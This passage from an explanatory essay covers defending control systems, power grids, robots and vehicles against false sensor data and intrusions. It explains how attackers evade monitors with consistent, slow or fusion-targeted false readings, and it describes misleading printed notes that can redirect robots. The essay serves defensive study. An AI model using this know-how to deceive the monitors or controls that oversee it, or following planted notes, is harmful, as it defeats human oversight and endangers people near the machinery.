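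This answers much of Dickson's argument about precision, and the tank example shows how it could work against an attacker. Suppose the sensor's reading may be wrong by up to *ε* metres in either direction. With the small network in control, a level that starts within *ε* of the 3 m target will stay within that range. If the engineers trust the datasheet and set *ε* to 0.01, they can prove that the level stays between 2.99 and 3.01 m. Radio interference that lowers the reading by 1 m would violate that assumption and bring the water to the rim, although the proof contains no error. If they set *ε* to 0.9 instead, they can prove only that the level stays below 3.9 m. This guarantee is much weaker, but it holds against any interference that shifts the reading by up to 0.9 m.

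The physical margin between the target and the rim makes this possible, but it also sets the limit. If the sensor error is 1 m or more, the network can no longer be guaranteed to keep the tank from overflowing, and engineers need a protection that doesn't use the sensor, such as the float switch. For the parcel robot's camera, nobody knows how to choose an *ε* that would include every misleading note and still leave the robot able to work.

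Ammann's second line of defence is to monitor the assumptions while the system runs. If observations differ from the model's predictions, a more cautious controller takes over. She mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation. Its developers represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, an approximation whose error has no proven limit. A monitor could detect when the real ball moves differently from the simulated one.

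Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* Ammann also answers, objected that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. He supports monitoring, but doubts that anyone can build cautious models that are still useful, and he called the plan "vaporware". The first objection is too strong, because the guarantee is conditional and it is sensible to use a monitor to check the condition. But the word "guaranteed" does make the plan easy to misunderstand.

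Monitoring is better at detecting faults, such as a blocked pipe or a worn part, than sabotage, because an attacker who controls the readings can supply ones that match the model, as Stuxnet did. The exception is a monitor with a source of information that the attacker can't reach.

Omohundro acknowledges that proofs about the software are enough only if an adversary is limited to the digital channels that the designers intended. Otherwise, as in a physical attack, engineers need a model of the physical device and of what the adversary can do to it, which goes beyond common practice. This is the normal case for a controller with sensors. Dickson asks whether the machine matches the proof, and Ammann replies that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system and that the hardware must resist tampering. That could work for a computer but would help less with a sensor that a supplier had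 tampered with.

Dickson is therefore right that a proof can't cover what its model leaves out, and the experiments with sound, light and printed notes show that attackers can exploit many such omissions. But he underrates what a conditional proof can do. HACMS didn't prove that the helicopter would not crash, but it closed a route that the attackers had been able to use before. Klein and colleagues also point out that verification makes the assumptions explicit, so engineers know where to concentrate their testing. A plant owner could use a list of those assumptions to decide which doors to lock and which sensors to duplicate.

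The two sides are closer on where the method applies than their language suggests. Ammann considers it best suited to well-understood, non-chaotic systems, such as electrical grids, and unsuited to chatbots or to problems that depend on individual behaviour. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite such closed systems to argue that the method is feasible, but cite AI in general to argue that it is important. For machinery, the closed systems are important in themselves. The water tank fits Ammann's description well, and a robot in a fenced cell can fit it if the proof covers only where the arm goes and how fast. A shop robot that takes spoken requests from customers does not fit it, because its safety depends on both language and the behaviour of individual people.

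## Whether fewer inputs make a system safer

Supporters of removing entry points would give the water tank as few sensors as possible, because an attacker can use each one to mislead the controller. But control theorists often recommend adding sensors, so that the controller can compare their readings and keep working when one is false.

Either can be right, depending on how the controller combines the readings. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of gaining control of any given level sensor, independently of the others. With three sensors instead of one, the chance that at least one is false rises from 2% to 5.9%. If the controller always acts on the lowest reading, one false sensor is enough to cause an overflow, and the two extra sensors have made the tank less safe. If it acts on the middle reading, the attacker needs at least two sensors, and the chance of that is

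3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%.

The extra sensors then make a successful attack about 17 times less likely, as long as attacks on them really are independent.

### How honest sensors outvote a false one

Suppose the water is 3 m deep and the three sensors read 3.0, 3.0 and 2.0 m. The middle reading is 3.0 m, and it stays at 3.0 m whatever the false sensor reads. The average would be 2.67 m, and the attacker could shift it by any amount. If two sensors both falsely read 2.0 m, the middle reading is 2.0 m and the controller treats the accurate sensor as the faulty one. With only two sensors, one of them false, the controller can detect that they disagree but can't determine which is wrong.

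Working out the true state of a system when some sensors may be false is called *secure state estimation*. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, analysed it for systems that follow linear equations:

*x*(*t*+1) = *A x*(*t*), *y*(*t*) = *C x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*).

Here *x* is the state, *y* is the list of sensor readings and *e* is the attacker's changes, which are zero for every sensor the attacker does not control. Fawzi and colleagues let the false readings take any value and limit only the number of sensors the attacker controls. They also assume the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, because taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state.

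Under these assumptions, a controller can recover the true state despite *q* false sensors exactly when the state stays *observable* after the removal of any 2*q* sensors, meaning that the remaining readings, collected over time, are enough to determine it. The number is 2*q* rather than *q* because the attacker can imitate a different state. If two states would produce different readings at only 2*q* sensors, the attacker can falsify half of those sensors to match the wrong state. Then *q* sensors match only the true state, *q* match only the wrong one, the rest match both, and no calculation can identify the true state.

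Fewer than half of the sensors can therefore be false if the controller is to correct the error. A system reaches this limit if each sensor alone is enough to determine the state, as at the tank. With three sensors, the controller can tolerate one false sensor, and with five it can tolerate two. With four it can still tolerate only one, so the fourth sensor gives an attacker another target without raising the number the controller can correct. The fourth sensor can help detect an attack, though, because two false sensors out of four produce a tie, which can trigger an alarm, whereas two out of three win the vote.

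Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems reach the limit, given enough readings over time, but there are important exceptions. Suppose the site has a second tank with one level sensor, while the first tank has three. If no pipe joins the tanks, an attacker can hide the second tank's level by falsifying its only sensor, even though the other three are accurate. If the second tank drains into the first at a rate that depends on its level, that level can also be inferred from how fast the first tank fills. The site then tolerates any one false sensor without needing an additional one.

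Finding the false sensors in a large plant can take too long. The most reliable method is to search for the smallest set of false sensors that could explain the readings, but the number of sets to try can double with each added sensor. Fawzi and colleagues therefore minimise the sum of the absolute errors, which a computer can do quickly. For three sensors on one tank, this gives the middle reading. In other systems, it may tolerate fewer false sensors than the search does.

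### False readings that agree with each other

The control centre of a power grid also relies on redundant sensors. It collects readings from meters across the network, estimates the grid's state from them, and looks for readings that don't fit the estimate. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed that this check fails against an attacker who changes several readings so that they stay consistent with each other.

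The control centre assumes that the readings *z* depend on the state *x* through a known matrix *H*, plus small errors *e*:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

The detector finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings *z* and raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, exceeds a threshold. The same method works for two tanks with three meters. One meter measures the level in the first tank, one measures the level in the second, and one measures the first level minus the second, so the rows of *H* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1).

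| Situation | First level | Second level | Difference | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 3 m | 2 m | 1 m | 0 |
| Attacker changes one meter | 2 m | 2 m | 1 m | 0.58 m |
| Attacker changes two meters | 2 m | 2 m | 0 m | 0 |

If the attacker changes only the first meter's reading, the readings contradict each other, because two equal levels can't differ by 1 m. If the attacker also changes the third meter's reading, all three readings are possible for a pair of tanks, and the alarm does not go off.

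In general, the attacker chooses an error *c* in the state and adds *Hc* to the readings. The result, *H*(*x* + *c*) + *e*, is exactly what untampered meters would read if the state were *x* + *c*. Liu, Ning and Reiter prove that with *m* meters and *n* state variables, an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always do this. In the example, *m* − *n* is 1, so any two meters are enough.

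The researchers simulated a standard test network with 300 buses (the junctions where power lines meet) and 1,122 meters. An attacker who wanted to put a specific error into one state variable needed only 10 meters in most cases. The general rule would guarantee success only above about 800 meters, because the network has roughly 300 state variables. Ten are usually enough because each meter overlaps with just a few neighbours. The total number of meters is therefore a poor guide to how well a grid resists false data.

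These attacks are hard to carry out. The attacker has to know the layout of the grid, which changes as operators take equipment in and out of service. However, *Partial grid false data injection attacks against state estimation* (Margossian, Sayed and colleagues, 2019) showed on a network with 14 buses that knowing one section of the grid can be enough. Many meters are also in guarded substations, and an experienced operator might notice that something was wrong. The simulations used a simplified linear model.

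### Protecting a few meters instead of all

Bobba and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, found that a defender can expose this kind of attack by protecting a well-chosen subset of the meters, as long as it is large enough to determine the state by itself. In the two-tank example, the owner could protect the two level meters. Any error in either level would then appear in a reading that the attacker can't change. By the same reasoning, protecting about 300 meters would be enough for the grid with 1,122.

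Supporters of removal can also cite this result. If the protected meters are enough to determine the grid's state, the owner could disconnect all the others without losing any security against false data. The unprotected meters even give an attacker a little influence, because the alarm has to tolerate ordinary measurement errors. But they also make the estimate more accurate and let operators keep estimating the state when a protected meter breaks, so most operators would have good reason to keep them.

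The result depends on protection that never fails, which Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015) call a very strong assumption in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*. In their model, how hard a meter is to compromise depends on how much the defender spends on it, so the defender must decide how to divide a budget among meters. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) describes a fast way to choose which existing meters to protect, and another for placing additional secure ones.

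Information about which sensors are secure also helps a detector interpret readings from the others. In simulations reported in *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023), this information raised the probability of detecting an attack by up to 30% without causing more false alarms. New inputs can also help check existing ones. Elrayyah and Sozer (2026), in *False Data Injection Attack Detection for DC Microgrids Using Partial Load Measurements*, used readings from customers' smart meters to detect false readings from current and voltage sensors in a small simulated grid. An attacker who could also falsify the smart meter readings might defeat this check, so the benefit depends on how well the owner can protect the meters.

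### Attacks that leave no trace in the readings

Some attacks are impossible to detect from the readings, however good the software is. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define an attack *u* as undetectable if two starting states *x*₁ and *x*₂ exist for which

*y*(*x*₁, *u*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*) at every time *t*.

The left side is what the sensors report during the attack, and the right side is what they would report in normal operation from a different starting state. For example, suppose the tank's only level sensor has read 1 m too low since the monitor started. Its readings are identical to those of an accurate sensor in a tank that had the same flows but started with the water 1 m lower. No program with access to only this sensor and the valve can tell the two cases apart, although a person with a measuring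 stick could.

How much an attacker has to falsify depends on the monitor. A *static* monitor checks each set of readings by itself, as the grid's mismatch test does. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that it cannot detect an attack that changes only the physical state. For example, if an intruder opens the tank's valve, the sensors correctly report a rising level and their readings remain consistent with one another. A *dynamic* monitor also checks whether the state changes over time as it should, so it would detect that the level is rising although the controller ordered the valve to close. To evade it, the attacker has to keep the readings consistent with the physics at every moment.

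An *active* monitor also adds a test signal, such as small random movements of the valve. This can expose an attacker who replays old recordings, as Stuxnet did, because the recordings won't show the effect of the new movements. But Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that test signals make no difference in the worst case. An attacker who knows the system well enough can alter the real readings by subtracting only the effect of the attack. The readings then still show the effect of the test signal, so the monitor doesn't detect the attack.

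They assume an attacker who knows every equation and the complete state of the system, though few real attackers would know this much. In one example, such an attacker steals water unnoticed from a reservoir in a simulated water network. They also found that if attackers need at least three sensors to stay undetected, the monitor can identify one false sensor but can't always identify two, even though it detects the attack. This agrees with the vote at the tank, where two false sensors cause a disagreement that the controller notices but resolves the wrong way.

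### A slow deception of the tank

An attacker can also stay within the small errors that a monitor tolerates, as with the plausibility checks described earlier. Cardenas gives slow attacks of this kind as one reason fault detection doesn't provide security.

Suppose a monitor receives a reading of the tank's level every 10 seconds. It predicts each reading from the previous one and the known flows, and raises an alarm if the two differ by 0.01 m or more. An attacker lowers the sensor's reading by a further 0.009 m each time. The controller responds by letting in 0.029 cubic metres a second instead of 0.02, which keeps the false reading at 3 m while the true level rises by 0.009 m every 10 seconds. The monitor predicts a rise of 0.009 m, but the reading stays the same. The difference is below the threshold, so the monitor raises no alarm. After 112 readings, or about 19 minutes, the water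 has risen by 1 m and reaches the rim.

| Monitor | Largest step the attacker uses | Time to overflow |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 5.5 minutes |
| Alarm at 0.01 m | 0.009 m | 19 minutes |
| Alarm at 0.002 m | 0.0018 m | 93 minutes |

A tighter threshold gives people more time to notice the water but causes more false alarms. If ordinary noise causes differences with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, a 2 mm threshold produces a false alarm about every two days, and a 1 mm threshold about every four minutes. Noise also forces the attacker to take smaller steps than the table assumes, because it would often push a step just under the threshold over it.

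A better monitor would add up the differences. In the small-step attack, they all have the same sign and total 0.018 m after ten readings. However, an error in the monitor's outflow figure could produce the same total. If the monitor uses an outflow of 0.02 cubic metres a second and the real figure is 9% lower, the level rises by an unexplained 0.0018 m every 10 seconds. The owner would need an accurate flow meter to distinguish an attack from a worn pipe fitting, and the flow meter would be another input.

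Adding a second, independent level sensor of a different kind gives more protection than comparing the first sensor with its own past readings, which limits only how fast an error can grow. If the monitor raises an alarm when the two sensors differ by 0.05 m, an attacker can't push the total error past 0.05 m without an alarm, even over a year. That limit is a strong argument for adding inputs. An independent level switch that shuts the inlet would also stop the overflow, and nobody would have to work out which sensor is right.

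### When several sensors fail together

The theory counts false sensors, but an attacker could falsify several with one action. If the tank has three identical pressure gauges on cables that run side by side, one radio signal might shift all three readings by a metre. The readings would still agree, so the controller would not detect the error.

Common-mode failures can defeat a vote even without an attacker. In November 2014, two of the three sensors measuring the airflow angle on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 stuck at nearly the same value, probably because they had frozen. The flight computers accepted the two that agreed and rejected the third, which was correct. They pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent. The crew restored normal handling by switching off part of the equipment supplying the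 false data.

The probabilities at the start of this section change a lot if the sensors share a weakness. If half of each sensor's 2% risk comes from a single cause that affects all three, the chance that an attacker controls at least two is about 1%, not 0.12%. The extra sensors then halve the risk instead of dividing it by 17.

Owners can allow for this by counting sensors that can fail from the same cause as one group. Suppose the tank has three identical pressure gauges, a float gauge and an ultrasonic gauge. A radio signal lowers the three pressure readings to 2 m while the other two correctly show 3 m. The middle of the five readings is 2 m, so the controller lets in too much water. If the owner removes two of the pressure gauges, the readings are 2, 3 and 3 m, and the middle one is correct. Fewer inputs make the tank safer here because the controller had been counting one piece of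 evidence three times. The controller could also keep all five gauges and count each type once, which would preserve the spares.

In the general condition, *q* would then be the number of shared causes the attacker can exploit, and the state would have to stay observable after removing any 2*q* groups. The groups are hard to identify because sensors of different types may still share a power supply, a network cable, a supplier or the program that reads them.

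All of a robot's cameras may pick up the same false information if it is in the scene itself. If someone sticks a misleading note on a parcel, for example, ten cameras will all read the same words correctly. More cameras would help against a laser that dazzles one of them, but not against the note. To check the note, the robot would need evidence from another source, such as a list of expected parcels.

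### Attacks on sensor fusion

Cars and robots often use *sensor fusion*, which combines different kinds of sensor, such as cameras, lidar and satellite positioning. Experiments suggest that a single attack is often enough to mislead such a system, even though its sensors work in different ways.

One reason is that fusion software usually weights its inputs by how accurate it believes them to be. With two position estimates that have typical errors *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the weight on the first is

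*w*₁ = (1/*σ*₁²) / (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²).

If satellite positioning has an error of 0.3 m and lidar positioning 0.1 m, the satellite signal gets 10% of the weight. If the lidar error grows to 0.9 m, for example on a road with few landmarks, the satellite signal gets 90%. An attacker who can falsify only the satellite signal would benefit most at that moment.

In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Junjie Shen and colleagues tested such an attack on positioning software of the kind used in self-driving cars. The attacker falsified only the satellite signal and waited for periods when the software relied on it heavily. In six recordings from real drives, the attack shifted the estimated position far enough to take a car off the road in at least 97% of attempts. The researchers used recorded data rather than a moving car, so the test shows a weakness in the fusion method but does not measure how often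 an attack on the road would succeed.

A learned fusion model may also depend on one input more than its designers intended. In *Fusion is Not Enough* (2024), Zhiyuan Cheng and colleagues successfully attacked six models that detect objects from camera and lidar data by changing only what the camera captured. In one test, a standard measure of detection accuracy fell from 0.824 to 0.353 although the lidar data were correct. Ordinary training does not force such a model to treat its inputs as independent evidence. The model learns whatever combination works best on the training data, in which the camera and lidar almost always agree.

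An attacker can also deceive a camera and a lidar with one object. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues designed objects shaped to do this, and the software that combines the two sensors' data failed to detect them in more than 90% of tests. The researchers printed some of the objects and confirmed the effect with real sensors. The collisions happened only in a simulator, where a car running an industry-grade driving system hit the object every time.

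These results show that a second sensor adds little security if the software can ignore it, or if one object can fool both sensors. They don't show that a car with only a camera would be safer, because an attacker could still try to mislead the camera, and the car would lose whatever protection the lidar gave against ordinary errors.

### Learned detectors and the laws of physics

Engineers can also train a model to recognise false readings. Physical laws then limit which readings an attacker can fake undetected. If a pipe splits in two, for example, the flow before the split must equal the sum of the flows after it. If the false readings break that rule, a simple check will expose them.

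In *ConAML*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested whether such rules protect learned detectors. They trained one detector on data from a simulated power grid with 46 power-flow readings and another on data from a small working water treatment plant with 25 sensors. Before the attack, the detectors classified 98.3% and 97.2% of cases correctly. The simulated attacker could alter only some sensors, didn't know the readings of the others and had no access to the detector. However, the attacker knew the physical rules linking the sensors they controlled and had similar data to train their own detector.

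The last column of the table compares the size of the false changes with the size of those made by an attacker who had full access to the detector and ignored the physical rules.

| System | Sensors the attacker controlled | False readings detected | Size of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 10 | 14.4% | 45% |
| Power grid | 13 | 4.3% | 57% |
| Power grid | 15 | 28.1% | 114% |
| Water plant | 2 | 1.3% | 10% |
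| Water plant | 5 | 2.3% | 12% |
| Water plant | 7 | 1.1% | 10% |

Attackers could still evade the detectors despite the physical rules, but at the water plant the rules limited what they could achieve. The false changes there were only about a tenth as large, which Li, Yang and colleagues attribute to the strict rules that link the flow meters. This supports adding sensors that measure related quantities, because each relation further restricts the false readings an attacker can use. The limit was much weaker in the power grid.

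Controlling more sensors did not reliably help the attacker avoid detection. The researchers explain that each extra sensor adds rules the attacker must satisfy. The result probably reflects their search method more than the system's security, because an attacker can always leave extra sensors alone. Similarly, at the water plant, an attacker who controlled seven sensors and knew all the other readings was detected 89.3% of the time, but could have done as well as the attacker in the table by ignoring the extra information. A better search method might therefore succeed more often than these figures suggest.

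The water plant's detector also had an easier task than a real one would. The researchers created its examples of false data by adding random noise to normal readings, which a careful attacker would not do. The study is good evidence that a detector with 97% accuracy in ordinary tests can fail against someone who tries to evade it, but weaker evidence about how a detector trained on realistic attacks would perform.

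Research on using machine learning to deceive with sensor data has paid less attention to defences than to attacks. In their review, *The ML-based sensor data deception targeting cyber physical systems*, Kaloudi and Li (2025) analysed 13 offensive approaches but only three defensive ones. Some newer detectors keep learning after installation so that they can adapt as a plant ages. *Adaptive anomaly detection for identifying attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025), a literature review, lists explanations and measures of uncertainty among the things they still need. A detector that keeps learning might also come to accept a slow deception as normal, especially if it updates itself without a trusted reference.

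Like any learned model added to a plant, the detector enlarges the attack surface. In a review of AI-based security for industrial control systems, Euom (2026) warns that an attacker who manipulates the model could cause physical harm. An owner can reduce this risk by letting the detector raise alarms but not send commands to the machinery.

### When to add a sensor and when to remove one

Taking a vote among extra sensors can help against false readings, but it does not protect the controller's own software. Many modern sensors contain a small computer and send their readings over a network. If a malformed message from one of them can exploit a flaw in the controller, an attacker needs to control only that sensor, however many others report correctly. In this case, the attack surface metric would correctly count the new connection as added exposure. A simple sensor with its own wire to the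 controller adds a reading without adding much software for an attacker to exploit.

The choice therefore depends on facts an owner could measure. To find out whether two sensors are independent, engineers could expose them to the same sound, light, radio signals and power disturbances, and record which readings move together. Ordinary accuracy tests don't show this. Engineers would also have to look for shared suppliers, cables and software, because a laboratory test could miss them.

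They could then falsify one input at a time and watch what the machine does. If a single false input can lead to an unsafe state, adding other sensors has not yet helped, and the owner should change how the controller combines them or remove the input. Learned fusion models need this test most, since nobody can tell from their parameters which input the model will follow when inputs conflict. If the attacker in the threat model could reach two inputs, the test also has to falsify both at once.

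The most useful evidence would come from testing the same machine with and without an extra sensor, against attackers who know the design and have the same time and equipment in both cases. Researchers would need to record physical results, such as overflows and collisions, along with false alarms and needless stops. Most of the experiments described here test attacks on one finished design, so they show that it can fail but not whether it would have been safer with fewer inputs.

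Such a trial would be cheap for the tank, and would probably show that one float gauge on its own wire helps more than two additional pressure gauges of the type already installed. The result for the parcel robot is harder to predict. A scale under the parcel could reveal that the robot has picked up the wrong one, but this helps only if the robot's software stops when the weight doesn't match, even when the camera shows a note saying that the scale is broken.

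## Which routes attackers use

A trial like this would measure how well a machine withstands false readings, but not how often attackers try to falsify them. If attackers nearly always come in through logins and network services, owners should secure those first, but closing ports won't help much if attackers come in through sensors or the model.

For each incident, it matters where the attacker first got in, what happened to the machinery, and whether removing or restricting an entry point would have stopped the attack. The last requires a judgement, which is often uncertain because an attacker who finds one way in closed may try another.

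### Poland's wind farms and heat plants

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and cold weather, attackers sabotaged at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They also attacked a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, describes how the attackers got in.

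Each farm had a device that combined a firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which let technicians connect from outside. Anyone on the internet could reach the VPN's login and enter with only a password. Some of these devices had previously had serious software flaws, so the attackers may not always have needed a password. CERT Polska couldn't recover complete logs because the attackers had reset the devices. It adds that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password could have given the attackers access to several farms.

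Much of the equipment inside still had its factory passwords. The attackers disabled the units that connect each farm to the grid operator, which cut off remote monitoring and control, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers' access put generation at risk, but that even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national grid.

At the large heat plant, the attackers entered through VPN accounts that also lacked a second login step. They then tried to erase data across the plant's network, but security software on its computers detected and blocked the attempt. Suspicious activity there dated back to March, so the software stopped the attack late, after the attackers had already got in. Some of the farms' control screens survived because their administrator passwords differed from the default and the attackers failed to guess them.

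A second, smaller heat plant was attacked the same morning, and its owner at first blamed a contractor's engineers doing maintenance there. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces the attack to one of the wind farms. The farm and the heat plant had no business relationship, but both had equipment on a private mobile network run by the grid operator. The attackers went from the farm's firewall to its mobile router, then across the private network to a PLC at the heat plant that still had its factory password. This PLC could reach the plant's other control equipment.

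After about 11 days inside the plant's network, the attackers stopped several controllers and locked them with new passwords. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

The grid operator had restricted one entry point by requiring its link to each farm's control unit to run over a simple serial cable, which makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to attack the operator. The affected farm met this requirement. But nobody had set a rule for the router's administration page, and the installer had connected it to the farm's ordinary network.

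The private network was also configured so that any device could contact any other. Suppose 1,000 devices share such a network, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of falling to an attacker in a given year. The chance that at least one of a plant's 999 neighbours does so is

1 − 0.999⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 63%.

If each device could contact only the grid operator, a compromised neighbour would have no direct route to the plant. CERT Polska recommends this restriction. It also advises owners to treat private mobile networks as untrusted, allow only the connections they need, and block access to administration pages from those networks. According to the agency, the misconfiguration that lets devices contact each other was common in Poland and is probably widespread elsewhere.

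These attacks support the case for removing entry points. But most of the farms' substations have no permanent staff, so closing remote access completely would mean sending a technician for every fault. The realistic remedy for the VPN was to restrict access with a second login step, prompt updates and different passwords at each site.

### Controllers that anyone on the internet can reach

Attackers don't need a chain of this kind when a controller is directly reachable from the internet. On 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and two other US agencies warned of attempts to attack such controllers in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. The attackers used public scanning services to find poorly protected PLCs, then accessed them with AI-generated scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory and program.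 The targeted PLC models included safety controllers, the type of equipment that Triton's makers had tried to reprogram.

The agencies mostly describe preparation, although they call this an active threat. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise summarises the activity as reconnaissance, development and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies don't explain in the advisory how they established that AI had written the scripts.

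Its first recommendations are to take an inventory, install security patches and make sure no PLC is accessible from the internet. It also recommends disabling web servers and communication protocols that owners don't use.

VPN Central's *Nearly 3,900 US industrial devices exposed as Iranian-linked hackers target Rockwell PLCs* relays a US government warning about a related campaign, in which attackers linked to Iran had targeted internet-facing Rockwell controllers since at least March 2026. The attackers caused disruption and financial losses, and in some cases changed the data shown on operators' screens. Internet scans found the nearly 3,900 exposed devices.

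Other counts are much higher because they cover more. In 2024 the scanning company Censys found about 145,000 industrial control services exposed worldwide. Forescout, a security company, found tens of thousands of exposed converters that connect old serial equipment to modern networks. It notes that an exposed converter may not have any of the flaws Forescout discovered. The Polish attackers disabled converters of this kind, though from another manufacturer.

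These counts don't measure how many plants an attacker could damage. A scan may include decoys, test equipment and controllers that run nothing important, and it misses devices on private networks. CERT Polska found that the PLC at the smaller heat plant had not been visible on the internet, so a scan would not have counted it towards Poland's exposure.

### Flaws in commercial robots

Robots have similar entry points. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on several robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, including the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots shared built-in secret keys, so someone within radio range could take full control of one. A compromised robot could then attack others nearby.

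The researchers said they contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped responding in July. After they published the flaw, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute updates soon. Earlier in 2025, Makris and Finisterre had also reported an undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's older Go1 quadruped. Unitree shut down the service and said outsiders had obtained its management key.

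Both problems were in functions the robots didn't need for walking or seeing. The Bluetooth connection, for example, is needed only during Wi-Fi setup. If a button on the robot switched it on for five minutes and the owner used it once a year, it would be on about 0.001% of the time. An attacker could still wait for that moment, but could no longer take over every robot they passed.

Researchers found the Unitree flaws, but strangers have taken over household robots. In 2024, owners of Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several US cities found that someone was steering their machines, one of which chased a dog, and shouting insults through the speakers. Ecovacs attributed the break-ins to reused passwords, while researchers had previously shown that they could bypass the PIN protecting the camera feed. Under either explanation, the attackers got in through the online connection and didn't have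 to deceive the robots' sensors.

### Satellite navigation

Interference with satellite navigation is the clearest evidence that attackers also use physical signals on a large scale. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. The signals are very weak after travelling about 20,000 km, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (*jamming*) or imitate them (*spoofing*). Radio waves travel 300 m in a millionth of a second, so a tiny error in an arrival time can shift the result considerably.

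Airlines and shipping companies regularly encounter GPS interference. The International Air Transport Association found that losses of GPS signal on aircraft rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Sweden's transport agency received 733 reports of interference from aircraft between January and late August 2025, compared with 55 in all of 2023. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 affected ships a day in the Gulf region. It counted more than 1,100 within a day of the start of US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026.

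Most attacks on cameras and microphones work only from a few metres away, but a navigation jammer can affect many vehicles at once. The main limit for a strong transmitter is the horizon. For a receiver at a height of *h* metres, the distance to the horizon in kilometres is about

*d* = 3.57 × √*h*.

An aircraft at 10,000 m can receive a signal from the ground up to about 357 km away, while a ship's antenna at 30 m has a horizon of about 20 km.

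It is less clear how often interference leads to an accident. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, and analysts blamed false satellite positions. A month later two tankers collided near the Strait of Hormuz during heavy interference, but authorities in the United Arab Emirates attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement. Crews can usually fall back on radar, visual landmarks or inertial navigation, which calculates position from measured movement.

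Interference can also be a side effect of military defences against drones, so not every affected ship or aircraft is an intended target. These cases are not specific to learned controllers, but a learned controller that relies on satellite positioning would receive the same false data.

Removing the receiver as an entry point would help only if the vehicle could manage without it. Adding another source of information has worked better. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia in April 2024 because approaches to the airport relied on GPS, and resumed them about a month later when an approach that didn't need GPS was available. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo system has also let suitable receivers check that navigation data came from its satellites, which makes spoofing harder but can't prevent jamming.

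### Have attackers deceived learned controllers outside the laboratory?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which an attacker caused physical harm by deceiving a learned controller with a laser, an adversarial patch or a printed instruction. The laboratory attacks on VLAs described earlier show that this is possible.

In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The taxis stayed where they were until somebody removed the cone. This was a deliberate physical attack on machines that rely heavily on learned models, and it needed no computer. But it didn't necessarily deceive the cars, since there really was an object on the bonnet. The attack exploited a reasonable safety response, much like the spoken warnings that halted robots in experiments.

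Deception of machine vision may already be routine in wartime. Russian forces laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and a US military technology official said in 2024 that this was meant to confuse missiles that recognise targets from images. It is not publicly known whether those missiles used learned models or whether the tyres worked.

The table compares the documented cases.

| Case | First entry | Physical effect | Would removing or restricting entry points have stopped it? |
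|---|---|---|---|
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | VPN reachable from the internet | Loss of remote control; generation continued | Probably |
| Large Polish heat plant, 2025 | VPN accounts without a second login step | None | Probably |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | A wind farm's VPN, then a shared mobile network | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly | Very probably |
| Siemens PLCs in the US, 2026 | Controllers reachable from the internet | None confirmed | Yes, in most cases |
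| Rockwell PLCs in the US, 2026 | Controllers reachable from the internet | Disruption at some sites | Yes, in most cases |
| Robot vacuum cleaners, 2024 | Online connection | Strangers steered the robots | Probably |
| Driverless taxis, 2023 | Cone on the bonnet | Cars stopped | No |
| Ships and aircraft, 2025–2026 | Radio signals | False or missing positions; possibly a grounding | No |

The industrial cases support closing network entry points first. Stuxnet and Triton also reached their targets through computers and files rather than by misleading a sensor from outside. However, these are cases that somebody noticed, investigated and published, so the table can't show what share of all attacks takes each route.

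Three things could explain the lack of confirmed attacks on learned controllers. The first is that attackers have easier options, such as logging in from abroad with a factory password. If owners close the easy routes, the harder ones may become more attractive.

The second is that few learned controllers operate where strangers can reach them. Many humanoid robots are still in pilot projects or inside factories. Driverless taxis are the main exception, and people have already interfered with them.

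The third is poor detection. The owner of the smaller Polish heat plant mistook sabotage for a contractor's error, even though the attackers had locked its controllers with new passwords. If an attacker misled a robot with a note on a parcel, the log might show only a plan that the robot carried out correctly, and the attacker could remove the note afterwards.

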